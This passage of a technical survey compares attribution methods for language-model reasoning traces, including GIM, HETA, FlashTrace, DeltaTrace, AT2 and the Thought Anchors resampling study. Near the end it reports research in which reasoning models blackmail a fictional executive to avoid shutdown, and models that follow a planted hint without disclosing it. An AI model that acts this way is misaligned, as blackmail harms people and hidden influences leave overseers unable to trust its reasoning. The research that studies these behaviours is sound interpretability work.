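| Gradient times input | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| AttnLRP | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| GIM | 0.67 | 0.50 |

GIM is much better than the two older methods and about level with AttnLRP. Some of its lead may come from the test, because GIM compares each token with whitespace, which the test also inserts. Integrated gradients did surprisingly badly on some models, which shows that scores can add up to the right total and still rank tokens badly. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, their comprehensiveness was at most 0.03 on five of the six datasets, well below that of gradient times input.

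The temperature change, which directly addresses attention self-repair, usually contributed the least of GIM's three parts. For Llama-3.2-1B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, comprehensiveness was 0.69 with the full method and 0.68 without the temperature change. It fell to 0.36 without the layer normalization change and to 0.45 without the halving. The results therefore support combining the three parts, but they are weak evidence that saturated attention is the main reason ordinary gradients rank tokens badly.

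Edin and colleagues also ranked connections inside the network on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The benchmark's main score, CPR, measures how much of the model's preference for the correct answer remains when only the highest-ranked connections are left intact. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients and 0.93 for ordinary gradients.

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) have since reported significantly better results than GIM on the same benchmark. Their method learns the ranking by repeatedly disabling everything outside the top k components, with a different random k each time, and adjusting the scores to preserve the model's answers. They prove that its first training step is equivalent to a form of gradient times input, so the later steps in effect correct a gradient ranking by testing it. They also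 cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that integrated gradients, and any other method that satisfies two standard conditions, can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how the model responds to changes near the input. One of the conditions is that the scores add up to the change in output.

### Second derivatives and HETA

Pramanik and colleagues try to detect what ordinary gradients miss by using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. HETA gives token i a score for its influence on a target token T:

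```
score_i = M_i × ( β S_i + γ KL_i )
```

M_i is the token's share of the attention flowing to the target through all layers. S_i measures the size of the second derivatives with respect to the token's embedding, and KL_i is the KL divergence between the target's predicted distributions with and without the token masked. The main experiments set β and γ to 0.5.

Second derivatives help where the gradient is zero but the output curves, but not on a plateau, where both derivatives are close to zero. In the two-cue example, the second derivatives of ln p are all about −0.00003. Together with the gradient, they give a predicted drop in log-probability of about 0.00007 nats when both cues are removed, but the actual drop is 5 nats. Masking one cue gives a KL divergence of only 0.007 nats, so HETA would also give both cues very low scores. The same problem occurs in Pramanik and colleagues' example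 of a smooth function, ln(1 + e^z) at very negative z. At z = −10, its first and second derivatives are both about 0.000045.

Their experiments nevertheless show large improvements. They used two measures that randomly blank out parts of the embeddings. Soft-NC blanks out more of the high-scoring tokens, which should change the output a lot. Soft-NS keeps more of those tokens, which should change it little. Higher is better for both. The table shows results on LongRA, which tests links between related words, such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", with distracting sentences in between. Each cell gives Soft-NC, then Soft-NS.

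| Model | Integrated gradients | Best competing result | HETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 1.87, 0.45 | 2.05, 0.50 | 10.3, 2.31 |
| Phi-3-Medium-14B | 1.95, 0.44 | 2.15, 0.49 | 10.8, 2.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.13, 0.13 | 1.55, 0.58 | 9.9, 2.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.20, 0.14 | 2.05, 0.61 | 10.1, 2.50 |

The second derivatives alone seem to account for little of this improvement. On GPT-J-6B, the Hessian term by itself had an average Soft-NC of 2.89, compared with 3.12 for the attention term, 2.23 for the KL term and 9.78 for all three together. In a more direct comparison, the researchers replaced the second derivatives with squared gradients and kept the rest of the method. This made the method moderately worse, as deleting the highest-scoring tokens lowered the output by an average of 0.52 instead of 0.61.

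Some of the reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. Pramanik and colleagues define another measure, DSA, as the share of the total score on relevant evidence minus the share on an irrelevant passage. HETA's scores are never negative, so its DSA can't exceed 1, but the paper reports values from 4.25 to 5.10. The average Soft-NC of 9.78 for GPT-J-6B also doesn't match the main results, which average 7.8 over the three datasets. In addition, parts of the paper describe the labels for relevant evidence as human annotations, although GPT-4o and GPT-5 supplied them. HETA may well rank tokens better than integrated gradients, but the size of its lead needs independent confirmation.

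### Early results on chain-of-thought prompts

Researchers applied gradient scores to chain-of-thought prompting before models trained specifically to reason became common. *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) compared chain-of-thought prompting with standard few-shot prompting, which gives the model a few example questions and answers. Chain-of-thought prompts also elicit intermediate reasoning.

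Across several open-source models, chain-of-thought prompting did not increase the gradient scores of the relevant words in the prompt, but it made those scores more stable when the researchers altered the question or the model's output varied.

The relevant words could have become more influential despite the first result. If the reasoning made the model more confident, saturation at the output would have reduced the gradients and could have hidden the increase. The stability result is harder to explain this way, but stable scores can still be wrong. The study also concerns the words in the prompt, so it can't identify the influential tokens in the reasoning itself.

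*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a method for estimating influence within the reasoning without gradients. It divides a trace into units and estimates how each one affects the log-probability of later units. It uses only forward passes, and the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of units. In tests on four reasoning models and five datasets, AttriCoT's scores predicted the effects of altering the input better than the alternatives' scores did.

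### Swapping a token and letting the model continue

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to an embedding, but replacing one token with another is a large change. A researcher can estimate the effect of a replacement by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two embeddings. In the head-of-state example, replacing "2024" with "2021" lowers the probability of "King Charles" from 0.98 to 0.02, so its log-odds fall by 7.78. Even if the log-odds changed linearly between the two embeddings, using the gradient of the log-probability at "2024" would give an estimated fall of (1 − 0.98) × 7.78, or 0.16 nats. The actual fall is 3.89 nats.

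A better approximation would still miss any effect on what the model writes next, because the gradient holds all later words fixed. In the longer version of the example, "Charles became king in 2022" stays in the text, so even a perfect estimate would recover only the direct effect of 0.03 nats. Integrated gradients, GIM and HETA have the same limit when applied to finished text.

Choosing a token is also a discrete step. Under greedy decoding, a small enough change to the embedding of "2024" doesn't change any later token unless two candidates are exactly tied. The gradient of the generated text with respect to that embedding is therefore zero almost everywhere, even though replacing "2024" with "2021" would usually change the answer.

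## Tracing influence backwards through a long reasoning trace

When every earlier token is scored for its effect on the final answer, most of the credit usually goes to the last reasoning tokens, which restate what earlier tokens established. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in Qwen3-8B on a question that requires following a chain of variable assignments. The reasoning tokens received about 80% of the credit, and over 90% when the reasoning was longer. The share of relevant prompt tokens that ranked in the top 10% of prompt tokens by credit fell from 26% without reasoning to below 10% when the model reasoned before answering. These measurements come from a single example, so they show that the problem exists but not how large it usually is.

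### A chain of three tokens

Suppose a question asks for half of 12 + 30. The model writes, "The sum is 42, so half is 21," and then answers "21". An attribution method gives each token a set of weights for the earlier tokens it depends on. The weights here are invented, and the rest of each token's weight goes to other words:

- The answer depends on the "21" in the reasoning with a weight of 0.90, on "42" with 0.05 and on "30" with 0.01.
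- The "21" in the reasoning depends on "42" with a weight of 0.80 and on "30" with 0.05.
- "42" depends on "30" with a weight of 0.50.

Direct attribution uses only the answer's own weights. To include indirect influence, a researcher multiplies the weights along each path from a token to the answer and adds the products. "42" then gets 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.77. "30" gets 0.01 directly, 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.07 through one intermediate token, and 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.36 through both.

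| Token | Direct attribution | One step back | All paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| "30" in the question | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| "42" | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| "21" in the reasoning | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The last column adds up to more than 1 because the same influence counts at every token it passes through.

### FlashTrace

Passing credit back normally takes a separate attribution run for every reasoning token. FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, treats a whole span of tokens as one target instead. A token's internal state is a sum of vectors, many of which come from earlier tokens. FlashTrace adds up the states in the span to get y, adds up one earlier token's contributions to them to get z, and computes

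```
score = max( 0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖ )
```

where ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values. If y is (3, 1) and z is (2, −1), removing z leaves (1, 2). The size falls from 4 to 3, so the score is 1. Removing a contribution of (−1, 0) would increase the size, so its score is 0. FlashTrace therefore can't show that a token worked against the output.

The first pass scores all earlier tokens for their contribution to the answer. The second targets the reasoning tokens, weighted by those scores, and passes their share of the credit back to the prompt. Pan and colleagues use one such backward step in their main experiments, the setting in the middle column of the table. For a target of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while Information Flow Routes (IFR), the fastest older method they tested, took over 38 minutes.

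### How DeltaTrace divides a measured difference

DeltaTrace, from October 2026, doesn't need the backward steps because it makes the reasoning part of the target. "30" then gets credit for making "42" more probable, whether or not the answer depends on "30" directly. Liang and colleagues define the quantity to explain as

```
F(x) = Σ_t ln P(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))
ΔF   = F(x_1) − F(x_0)
```

Here y is the stored response, x_1 is the original prompt, and x_0 is the same prompt with every token under study replaced by an end-of-sequence token. The drawback is that every response token counts towards the score, even if it is unrelated to the answer. A distracting sentence that leads the model into a 300-token detour can get a large score because it makes the detour probable.

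DeltaTrace runs the model on both prompts and then makes one backward pass to divide ΔF among the prompt tokens. Ordinary backpropagation uses each operation's slope at the original input, which can be almost zero when the output is saturated. DeltaTrace uses the slope between the two runs. If an operation turns a into h, this slope is

```
(h_1 − h_0) / (a_1 − a_0)
```

In the earlier example of two redundant statements, the gradients were almost zero, but the slope between the two runs attributes 2.5 nats to each statement. Together these account for the full 5-nat drop when both are missing.

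Many operations multiply two quantities that both change, such as an attention weight and the value it applies to. Suppose the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the value from 1 to 2, so their product rises from 0.2 to 1.2. DeltaTrace multiplies each change by the average of the other quantity. This assigns 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 to the value and 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 to the weight, which add up to the full rise of 1.0. Other ways of dividing the rise would also give the right total, so although ΔF is measured, each token's share of it depends partly on the chosen rule.

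### Signed scores and sentence scores

At the end of the backward pass, DeltaTrace multiplies the change in each token's embedding by the slopes that reach it. This gives each token a score in nats, and the scores add up to ΔF. Tokens with positive scores support the stored response, and those with negative scores oppose it. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, the question concerns only the author of a play, but the passage names both a playwright, William Shakespeare, and a composer, William Walton. A researcher would want to separate the words in such a passage that favour the response from those that favour a rival.

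The scores are shares of one difference, so a sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. A sentence whose tokens score 1.8, 0.4 and −0.7 scores 1.5 nats. This is the sentence's share of the effect of masking everything under study, and masking it alone could have a very different effect. For example, each of the two redundant statements scores 2.5 nats, but masking only one of them lowers the log-probability by 0.007 nats.

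Strong positive and negative scores can also cancel out in a sum. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (Wang, 2026) scores each segment on consistency as well as strength. Its training method uses segments with high strength but only moderate consistency, on the view that they contain reflection.

### Deletion tests: RISE and MAS

Both methods' main tests check whether the highest-scoring prompt tokens really matter to the response. The RISE deletion test works as follows:

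1. Rank the prompt tokens by their scores.
2. Mask the top 5% and measure the log-probability of the stored response again.
3. Continue in steps of 5% until all the tokens are masked.
4. Rescale the results so that the full prompt gives 1 and the fully masked prompt gives 0, and compute the area under the curve.

A smaller area is better, because masking important tokens first makes the curve fall early. With four steps, a curve of 1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 has an area of 0.30, while a straight line from 1 to 0 has an area of 0.50.

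MAS adds a penalty when the sizes of tokens' attribution scores don't match the effects of masking them. If the response score has fallen to 0.4 but the unmasked tokens still hold 70% of the total attribution, the penalty at that step is 0.3. The formula in Pan and colleagues' paper instead uses the share already masked, which would penalize even a perfect match. This is presumably a misprint, because their reported penalties are much too small for that formula.

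### DeltaTrace compared with FlashTrace

Liang and colleagues used the 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues had released, which cover 13 tasks. DeltaTrace had a lower RISE than FlashTrace on 10 tasks with Qwen3-8B and on 9 with Qwen3.5-9B, some of whose layers use a running memory instead of standard attention. It had a lower MAS on 11 tasks with Qwen3-8B and on 12 with Qwen3.5-9B. The table shows three tasks: MATH, where DeltaTrace had its largest gain in RISE on Qwen3-8B; MoreHopQA, which requires combining several facts; and the retrieval task where DeltaTrace did worst.

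| Task and measure | Qwen3-8B, FlashTrace | Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace | Qwen3.5-9B, FlashTrace | Qwen3.5-9B, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, RISE | 0.349 | 0.232 | 0.378 | 0.264 |
| MATH, MAS | 0.446 | 0.332 | 0.484 | 0.337 |
| MoreHopQA, RISE | 0.128 | 0.070 | 0.209 | 0.143 |
| MoreHopQA, MAS | 0.205 | 0.155 | 0.289 | 0.200 |
| Retrieving 8 hidden numbers, RISE | 0.352 | 0.429 | 0.370 | 0.403 |
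| Retrieving 8 hidden numbers, MAS | 0.427 | 0.605 | 0.439 | 0.589 |

The deletion test favours DeltaTrace, because DeltaTrace masks tokens the same way the test does and scores the same full response. FlashTrace starts from the answer, so it measures something somewhat different. This may explain part of the gap on MATH, where the reasoning makes up most of the response.

A separate test measures how much of the known evidence appears among the highest-ranked tokens. For Qwen3-8B on the task with 8 hidden numbers, DeltaTrace's top 10% of tokens contained 13.6% of the evidence, compared with 7.7% for FlashTrace. DeltaTrace's RISE was worse, so a ranking can place more of the evidence near the top and still do worse at lowering the response's probability.

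The result of the evidence test also depends on which tokens are ranked. On one variable-tracking task, Pan and colleagues reported that FlashTrace found 69.8% of the evidence and IFR found 13.6%. When Liang and colleagues ranked only the tokens in the passage, FlashTrace found 72.4%, IFR 81.2% and DeltaTrace 93.8%. Much of FlashTrace's original lead over IFR probably came from IFR assigning credit to text outside the passage.

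The two methods take similar amounts of compute. On 16 examples, DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds in total and used at most 18.8 GB of memory, while FlashTrace took 12.2 seconds and used at most 21.5 GB. Pan and colleagues kept only responses with correct answers for their main tests, so there is little evidence on how well either method traces an error.

### How many backward steps are enough

The September 2026 paper *Tracing the Evidence* argues that FlashTrace gives the original evidence too little credit because it takes only a few backward steps. In the three-token chain, "30" scores 0.08 with one step and 0.44 when all paths are added up. In the paper's main example, the important detail in an image is an officer's cap. Direct attribution ranked the relevant patch 164th out of 176. Following the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd.

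The paper's method, VTrace, computes the sum over all paths at once. If W contains the weights between every pair of tokens, then, leaving out an initial rescaling of the weights,

```
R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I
```

The sum is finite because a token can influence only later tokens. The constant γ controls how much long paths count. In the chain, "30" scores 0.44 if γ is 1 but only 0.07 if γ is 0.5, so early evidence can get little credit even when the sum includes every path.

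On six visual reasoning benchmarks, VTrace reduced the average deletion score by 18% when it ranked image and text tokens together. VTrace also rebalances credit between images and text, so the additional paths may explain only part of the gain.

Results from text models don't support the objection so far. On MoreHopQA, FlashTrace had a RISE of 0.127 with no backward steps, 0.128 with one, 0.130 with two and 0.133 with three. MAS stayed between 0.205 and 0.209. Pan and colleagues describe the first step as a significant improvement, but it barely changed either score. One likely reason is that the test compares prompt tokens only with each other. If a similar fraction of every prompt token's credit goes to the reasoning, the order of the prompt tokens stays the same. Tracing each reasoning token separately lowered RISE to 0.116, but took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72.

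### Learning which attention heads to trust

AT2, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns from ablations (experiments that remove tokens) how to turn attention into attribution scores. Its score for a source, which can be a token or a sentence, is

```
score(source) = Σ_h θ_h × attention_h(source)
```

Here attention_h is the attention that head h pays to the source while the model generates the target sentence, and θ_h is the learned weight of that head. Training works as follows:

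1. Mask each source token with a probability of one half by blocking attention to it, as Bogdan and colleagues do for whole sentences.
2. Record the log-odds of the stored target sentence.
3. Adjust the weights so that the summed scores of the unmasked tokens correlate as closely as possible with these log-odds.

Unlike deleting one token at a time, random masking gives credit to redundant tokens. Removing one of the two redundant statements lowers the answer's probability by less than 0.007 if the other is present and by 0.986 if the other is already missing. The average is 0.497, the same score integrated gradients gave.

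Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on the thoughts of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using questions about reading passages and opinions on global issues. They measured how much the target's log-probability fell after removing the five highest-scoring sources, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects of random ablations. AT2 did better on both measures than average attention or gradient norms. It was about as accurate as fitting a separate linear model to each example using many ablations, even when it was trained on a general set of reasoning problems.

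Training AT2 took 32 ablations on each of 2,000 examples, or about 64,000 forward passes. After that, scoring a new example took less than half the time of one forward pass. AT2 therefore uses less compute overall than a method that needs 32 ablations per example once it has scored about 2,000 new examples.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that AT2 can't represent interactions between tokens. Attention also affects the probabilities of all the candidate words, not only the one the model writes. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to tokens relevant to both, and AT2 can't identify which of those tokens supported the word the model wrote.

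AT2 also doesn't pass credit back from one thought to another. In one example, the model's final thought lists social harmony, economic diversity and political stability as benefits of religious freedom. The response repeats this list almost word for word, and AT2 highlights that thought. This correctly identifies the direct effect, but it doesn't show where in the reasoning the model settled on those benefits.

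### Support for the stored text and effects on new text

Like gradients, the deletion and ablation tests keep the generated text fixed, so they measure only how much the earlier tokens raise the probability of that text. Masking "30" in the question about half of 12 + 30 makes the original "42" less probable, but if the model generated a new answer from the masked question, it might write a different number, ask for the missing one or guess 42 anyway.

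A high score can therefore reflect wording alone. An instruction to use British spelling makes a response full of words like "colour" more probable, but removing the instruction wouldn't change the answer. A score can also miss a token's influence on the answer. Masking "30" may lower the log-probability of the stored "42" but not of any later token, even though a model that wrote a different sum there would also write a different answer.

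Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran one experiment in which the model generated new text. They kept only the passages that AT2 scored highest, had the model answer again, and found that its answers to HotpotQA questions improved. This supports AT2's choice of passages but doesn't test the scores for individual thoughts.

Liang and colleagues also derive what their kind of comparison would measure if the model could continue freely. If the reference is a token drawn at random from the model's own distribution, the average difference in reward is the token's advantage. In the head-of-state example, with a reward of 1 for King Charles, the advantage is the influence compared with the average, but with a sign, so it is 0.05 for "2024" and −0.91 for "2021". They present this only as a derivation, and estimating it for a real trace would again require rollouts.

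## Sentence-level importance in the Thought Anchors study

Resampling at every token is impractical for long reasoning traces, so in *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues resampled at every sentence. They call sentences with an outsized influence on the rest of the trace "thought anchors".

"Thought Anchors" studies sentences partly to save computation. It also argues that a sentence is more coherent than a token and often matches one reasoning step, while a paragraph is more likely to mix several. In a post about the study, Bogdan and Macar add that a sentence often makes a single claim. Sentences are also easier to classify by what they do, such as stating a plan or carrying out a calculation, so the researchers could compare types of sentences.

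### Design and cost

Bogdan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, 10 times on each of 1,000 MATH problems and picked 10 problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, and they drew 100 rollouts at each sentence.

The sentence-level analysis takes about 14,400 rollouts for an average trace. Resampling at every token would take about 420,800, or 29 times as many. If the average rollout is half as long as the trace, the sentence-level analysis generates about 30 million tokens per trace, and a token-level analysis would generate about 885 million. Forking Paths Analysis would need even more because it draws separate rollouts for each probable alternative token.

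Ten problems are a small sample, but the main results also held for a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same problems. For the first model, the analysis leaves out the end of each trace, where more than 98% of rollouts already gave the same answer.

### Three definitions of importance

Bogdan and colleagues compare three ways to measure how much a sentence S_i matters to the final answer. Let F_i be the distribution of answers when they interrupt the model after S_i and force it to answer, which they do 100 times. Let P_i be the distribution of answers in rollouts that keep S_i, and Q_i the distribution in rollouts that start just before it, so that the model writes a new sentence T_i in its place. Then

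```
forced-answer importance  = KL( F_(i−1) ‖ F_i )
resampling importance     = KL( Q_i ‖ P_i )
counterfactual importance = KL( Q_i, only where T_i differs in meaning from S_i ‖ P_i )
```

The last definition needs a filter because the model often writes nearly the same sentence again, and those rollouts provide little evidence about what would happen without the original sentence. A small embedding model turns each sentence into a vector of 384 numbers, and T_i counts as different if the cosine similarity between its vector and that of S_i is below 0.8. This threshold is the median similarity across all pairs of original and replacement sentences, so the filter discards about half of the rollouts overall, though the share varies by sentence.

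Suppose 80% of rollouts are correct when the model keeps a sentence, and 30% are correct when it writes something with a different meaning. If 70% of the replacements only reword the original, rollouts that start before the sentence are correct 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65% of the time. Resampling importance is then 0.06 nats, while counterfactual importance is 0.58 nats. The difference is like that between comparing "2024" with the average and comparing it with "2021".

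Bogdan and colleagues suggest that resampling importance may be too high for sentences that the model usually repeats. In this example it is too low, although sampling noise could still make it too high. With two possible answers and 100 rollouts on each side, noise alone produces an average KL divergence of about 0.01 nats. Filtering increases this average to about 0.055 nats if only 10 of the replacement rollouts remain, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable when so few are left.

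### The base-16 example

One of the problems is to find how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four bits, which makes 20, but 6 is 0110 in binary and the number's leading zero doesn't count.

In the correct trace, the model calculates 5 × 4 = 20 in sentence 8 and repeats this answer in sentence 11. The success rate in rollouts falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 the model proposes converting the number to decimal and counting the bits it needs, and the success rate rises sharply. The conversion gives 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, and the model reaches the answer of 19 bits in sentence 41.

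Sentence 13 has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace, but forced answering misses it. The only result in the text at that point is still 20, so a model forced to answer right after sentence 13 has little basis for answering 19. As with "negative" in the cubic-roots example, forced answering would attribute the change to the later calculations. Sentence 12 already mentions checking for a leading zero, but the success rate was still low after it, so doubt alone wasn't enough to change the outcome.

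Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. Three led to a wrong answer, including one that correctly gave the first digit as 0110. Of the two that led to the right answer, one proposed converting to decimal, as sentence 13 did, so the filter should discard it. That would leave one success in four. The list has only one rollout per sentence, so it illustrates how the filter works but can't measure the effect.

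### Which types of sentences matter most

GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types. Calculations were the most common (32.7%), followed by recalled facts (20.1%), plans (15.5%) and expressions of uncertainty (14.0%), which include backtracking.

Forced-answer importance was highest for calculations. Counterfactual importance was highest for plans and expressions of uncertainty, and lower for calculations and recalled facts. Checks of earlier work also scored low, and statements of the final answer scored lowest.

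The two rankings are compatible because a plan can determine which calculation comes next, as in the base-16 trace. If the model almost always does the same calculation after that plan, resampling the calculation has little effect.

Rollouts can also measure a sentence's effect on a particular later sentence:

```
effect of S_i on a later sentence L = P(L appears | S_i kept)
                                    − P(L appears | S_i replaced by a different meaning)
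```

L counts as appearing in a rollout if the rollout contains a sentence whose similarity to L is at least 0.8. One problem is to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. A plan to count the 4s in the units place made the sentence "Starting with the 4's" 39 percentage points more likely. Later, the model remarked that its result seemed large, which made a step-by-step recheck 32 percentage points more likely.

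The standard error of such an effect can reach 7 points, so some of the weaker links that Bogdan and colleagues report, such as one of 6 points, may be noise. Their pseudocode also leaves out the filter on meaning, so it isn't clear whether they used the filter to compute the reported numbers.

### Averaging attention by sentence

Bogdan and colleagues also built two sentence scores from token-level signals inside the model. One of them uses attention:

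1. For each attention head, average the attention weights over all pairs of tokens in two sentences. This gives one number for each pair of sentences.
2. For each sentence, average the attention it gets from later sentences, leaving out the closest ones.
3. Find the heads that concentrate their attention on a few sentences, and average their scores.

Thought Anchors measures how concentrated a head's attention is by its kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. If one sentence out of 100 gets all of a head's attention, the kurtosis is about 98. If half the sentences get equal attention and the other half get none, the kurtosis is 1. The heads with the highest kurtosis are the "receiver heads".

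A head's kurtosis on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with its kurtosis on the other half, so the same heads tend to be receiver heads across problems. Receiver heads also tend to attend most to the same sentences. The average correlation between their scores was 0.60, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads.

Receiver heads attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks, and little to calculations. Checks rank high by attention but low by counterfactual importance, possibly because later text often refers to a check that found no error, even though the check didn't change the answer.

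Attention to a sentence doesn't prove that the sentence influences the output, so the researchers disabled 512 of the model's 1,920 attention heads and measured its accuracy on 32 problems. Accuracy fell from 64% to 28% when they disabled receiver heads and to 37% when they disabled other heads, mostly from the same layers. This suggests that receiver heads matter somewhat more than other heads, but the experiment didn't test whether the sentences they attend to are important. With 256 heads disabled, the difference was only 4 points, well within the margin of error.

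### Attention suppression

The other score is the measure of direct effects from the first section. It is computed by blocking attention to one sentence in every head and layer, then taking the KL divergence between the later token predictions with and without the block. The effect on a later sentence is the average log KL divergence of its tokens.

Averaging logarithms reduces the weight of a single strongly affected token. If three tokens have KL divergences of 0.001, 0.001 and 1, their ordinary average is 0.33, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives only 0.01. A sentence that depends on an earlier one only for a single number could therefore get a low score.

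In the base-16 trace, suppression links the decision to recheck in sentence 12 with the conflicting result of 19 bits in sentence 43 and with the suggestion in sentence 66 that leading zeros explain the difference. These links make sense to a reader, though Bogdan and colleagues chose this trace as an illustration.

Wei and colleagues, who developed AttriCoT, object that suppression doesn't measure the effect on the sentence the model actually wrote. If a token keeps its probability of 0.5 while the rest of the probability moves from one alternative to another, the KL divergence can be large even though the written text is exactly as likely as before. They also point out that the method removes only one sentence at a time, while AttriCoT can use experiments that remove several.

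### How well the measures agree

The table compares both scores with the effects on later sentences measured by resampling. The middle column gives the average rank correlation over the 20 traces. The last column converts this correlation into the probability that the two measures put a random pair of scores in the same order, assuming roughly normal distributions. Unrelated measures would agree 50% of the time.

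| Score compared with resampling | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from receiver heads | 0.22 | about 57% |
| Attention suppression, all distances | 0.20 | about 57% |
| Attention suppression, fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | about 62% |

Attention and suppression scores agree with resampling scores consistently but weakly. The correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces for attention and in 19 for suppression. Noise in the resampling scores probably explains only part of the disagreement. Even if half of the variation in these scores were noise, correcting for it would raise the correlation between suppression and resampling to only about 0.28. Attention scores take little compute and may help a researcher decide where to resample first, but they can't replace rollouts for measuring a particular sentence's importance.

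### Objections and replies

The similarity threshold may make calculations look less important than they are. "So the total is 42" and "So the total is 44" differ by one number, so an embedding model would probably give them very similar embeddings. The filter would then discard the wrong total as a rewording of the right one, although comparing the two is the best way to tell whether the calculation matters. Bogdan and colleagues defend filtering by showing that the model rewords some types of sentences more often than others, but this doesn't show that the filter correctly detects differences in meaning.

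Some conclusions are overdetermined: the model would reach them in several ways. In the base-16 trace, it calculates the decimal value twice, getting 419,430 each time. Either calculation may therefore seem unimportant on its own, like the redundant statements in earlier sections. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis needs refinement for such cases, and that they did not formally study how models correct errors.

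A sentence's position also affects its attention score. Attention weights add up to 1, so a sentence late in a trace shares attention with more earlier sentences, which lowers its score. But late sentences are also closer on average to the text that follows them, which raises their scores. Leaving out the closest sentences only partly corrects for these effects. Bogdan and colleagues say exploratory checks found no sign that the effects invalidate their results, but they don't report the numbers.

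Suppression, like other deletion methods, gives the model unnatural input. Bogdan and colleagues respond that suppression scores correlate with resampling scores, which come only from text the model could have written. But the correlation is 0.20, which gives limited reassurance that the unnatural input doesn't distort the results.

An average sentence has 29 tokens, and one of them may be decisive. In sentence 13, it could be "Alternatively", "calculate" or "decimal". Rollouts from before and after the sentence measure only the combined effect of its tokens. As with any resampling at widely spaced positions, this loses precision, and opposite changes can cancel out, as they do in summed answer gains. Bogdan and Macar describe sentences only as a reasonable starting point and expect better ways of dividing a trace. Resampling at every token in just the five highest-scoring sentences would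 take about 14,500 rollouts at 100 per token, roughly doubling the compute of the original analysis.

### Ideas that return after removal

*Thought Branches*, the follow-up study, deals with overdetermined ideas by removing them repeatedly. Macar and colleagues define a sentence's resilience as the number of rounds it takes to get rid of its idea:

1. Resample the trace from the sentence onward.
2. Find the new sentence that is closest in meaning to the original.
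3. If the similarity is above a threshold, resample from that sentence and count another round.
4. Stop when no similar sentence appears, or after a set number of rounds.

They then use the rollouts in which the idea never returns to define a stricter measure:

```
counterfactual++ importance = KL( answers when no later sentence resembles S_i ‖ P_i )
```

Macar and colleagues tested this on four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where the model acts as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. For each model, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and drew 100 rollouts at each sentence. GPT-4.1-mini classified the outcomes.

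All types of sentences had similar importance by the original measure. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove, disappearing after one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, lower than that of plans. Macar and colleagues conclude that self-preservation statements did little to cause the blackmail. Inserting such statements also had almost no effect, which supports this conclusion without relying on the new measure.

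The result for plans is harder to interpret, because selecting rollouts in which an idea never returns can also select for particular outcomes. Suppose 60% of rollouts end in blackmail whether or not the model states a plan early on, but every rollout that ends in blackmail states the plan at some point before acting. Replacing the early plan then has no effect on the blackmail rate. But none of the rollouts without a plan anywhere end in blackmail, so the counterfactual++ importance is very large. This problem affects self-preservation statements less, because a model can carry out blackmail without mentioning survival.

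#### Influence spread over many sentences

Some influence is spread across many sentences of a trace. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and collected 40 traces in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They removed the hint from the question, kept the first part of the trace, and let the model continue 100 times. As they kept more of the trace, the hinted answer usually became more common gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. Looking for a single thought anchor in such a trace could therefore be misleading.

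The researchers also tried a design that spreads rollouts over many traces. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates, and the researchers generated 500 traces for each version of each résumé. They resampled only once from each sentence, grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters per résumé, and averaged the change in the rate of "yes" decisions within each cluster. One rollout on each side of the comparison gives a very noisy estimate for a single sentence, but the average over 1,000 sentences has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

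These averages can separate influence from correlation. Traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in rejection 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no influence because the earlier reasoning had already settled the decision. Describing a candidate as overqualified did make rejection more likely. The method can find types of sentences that matter, but it can't explain an individual trace.

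### Predicting importance from internal activations

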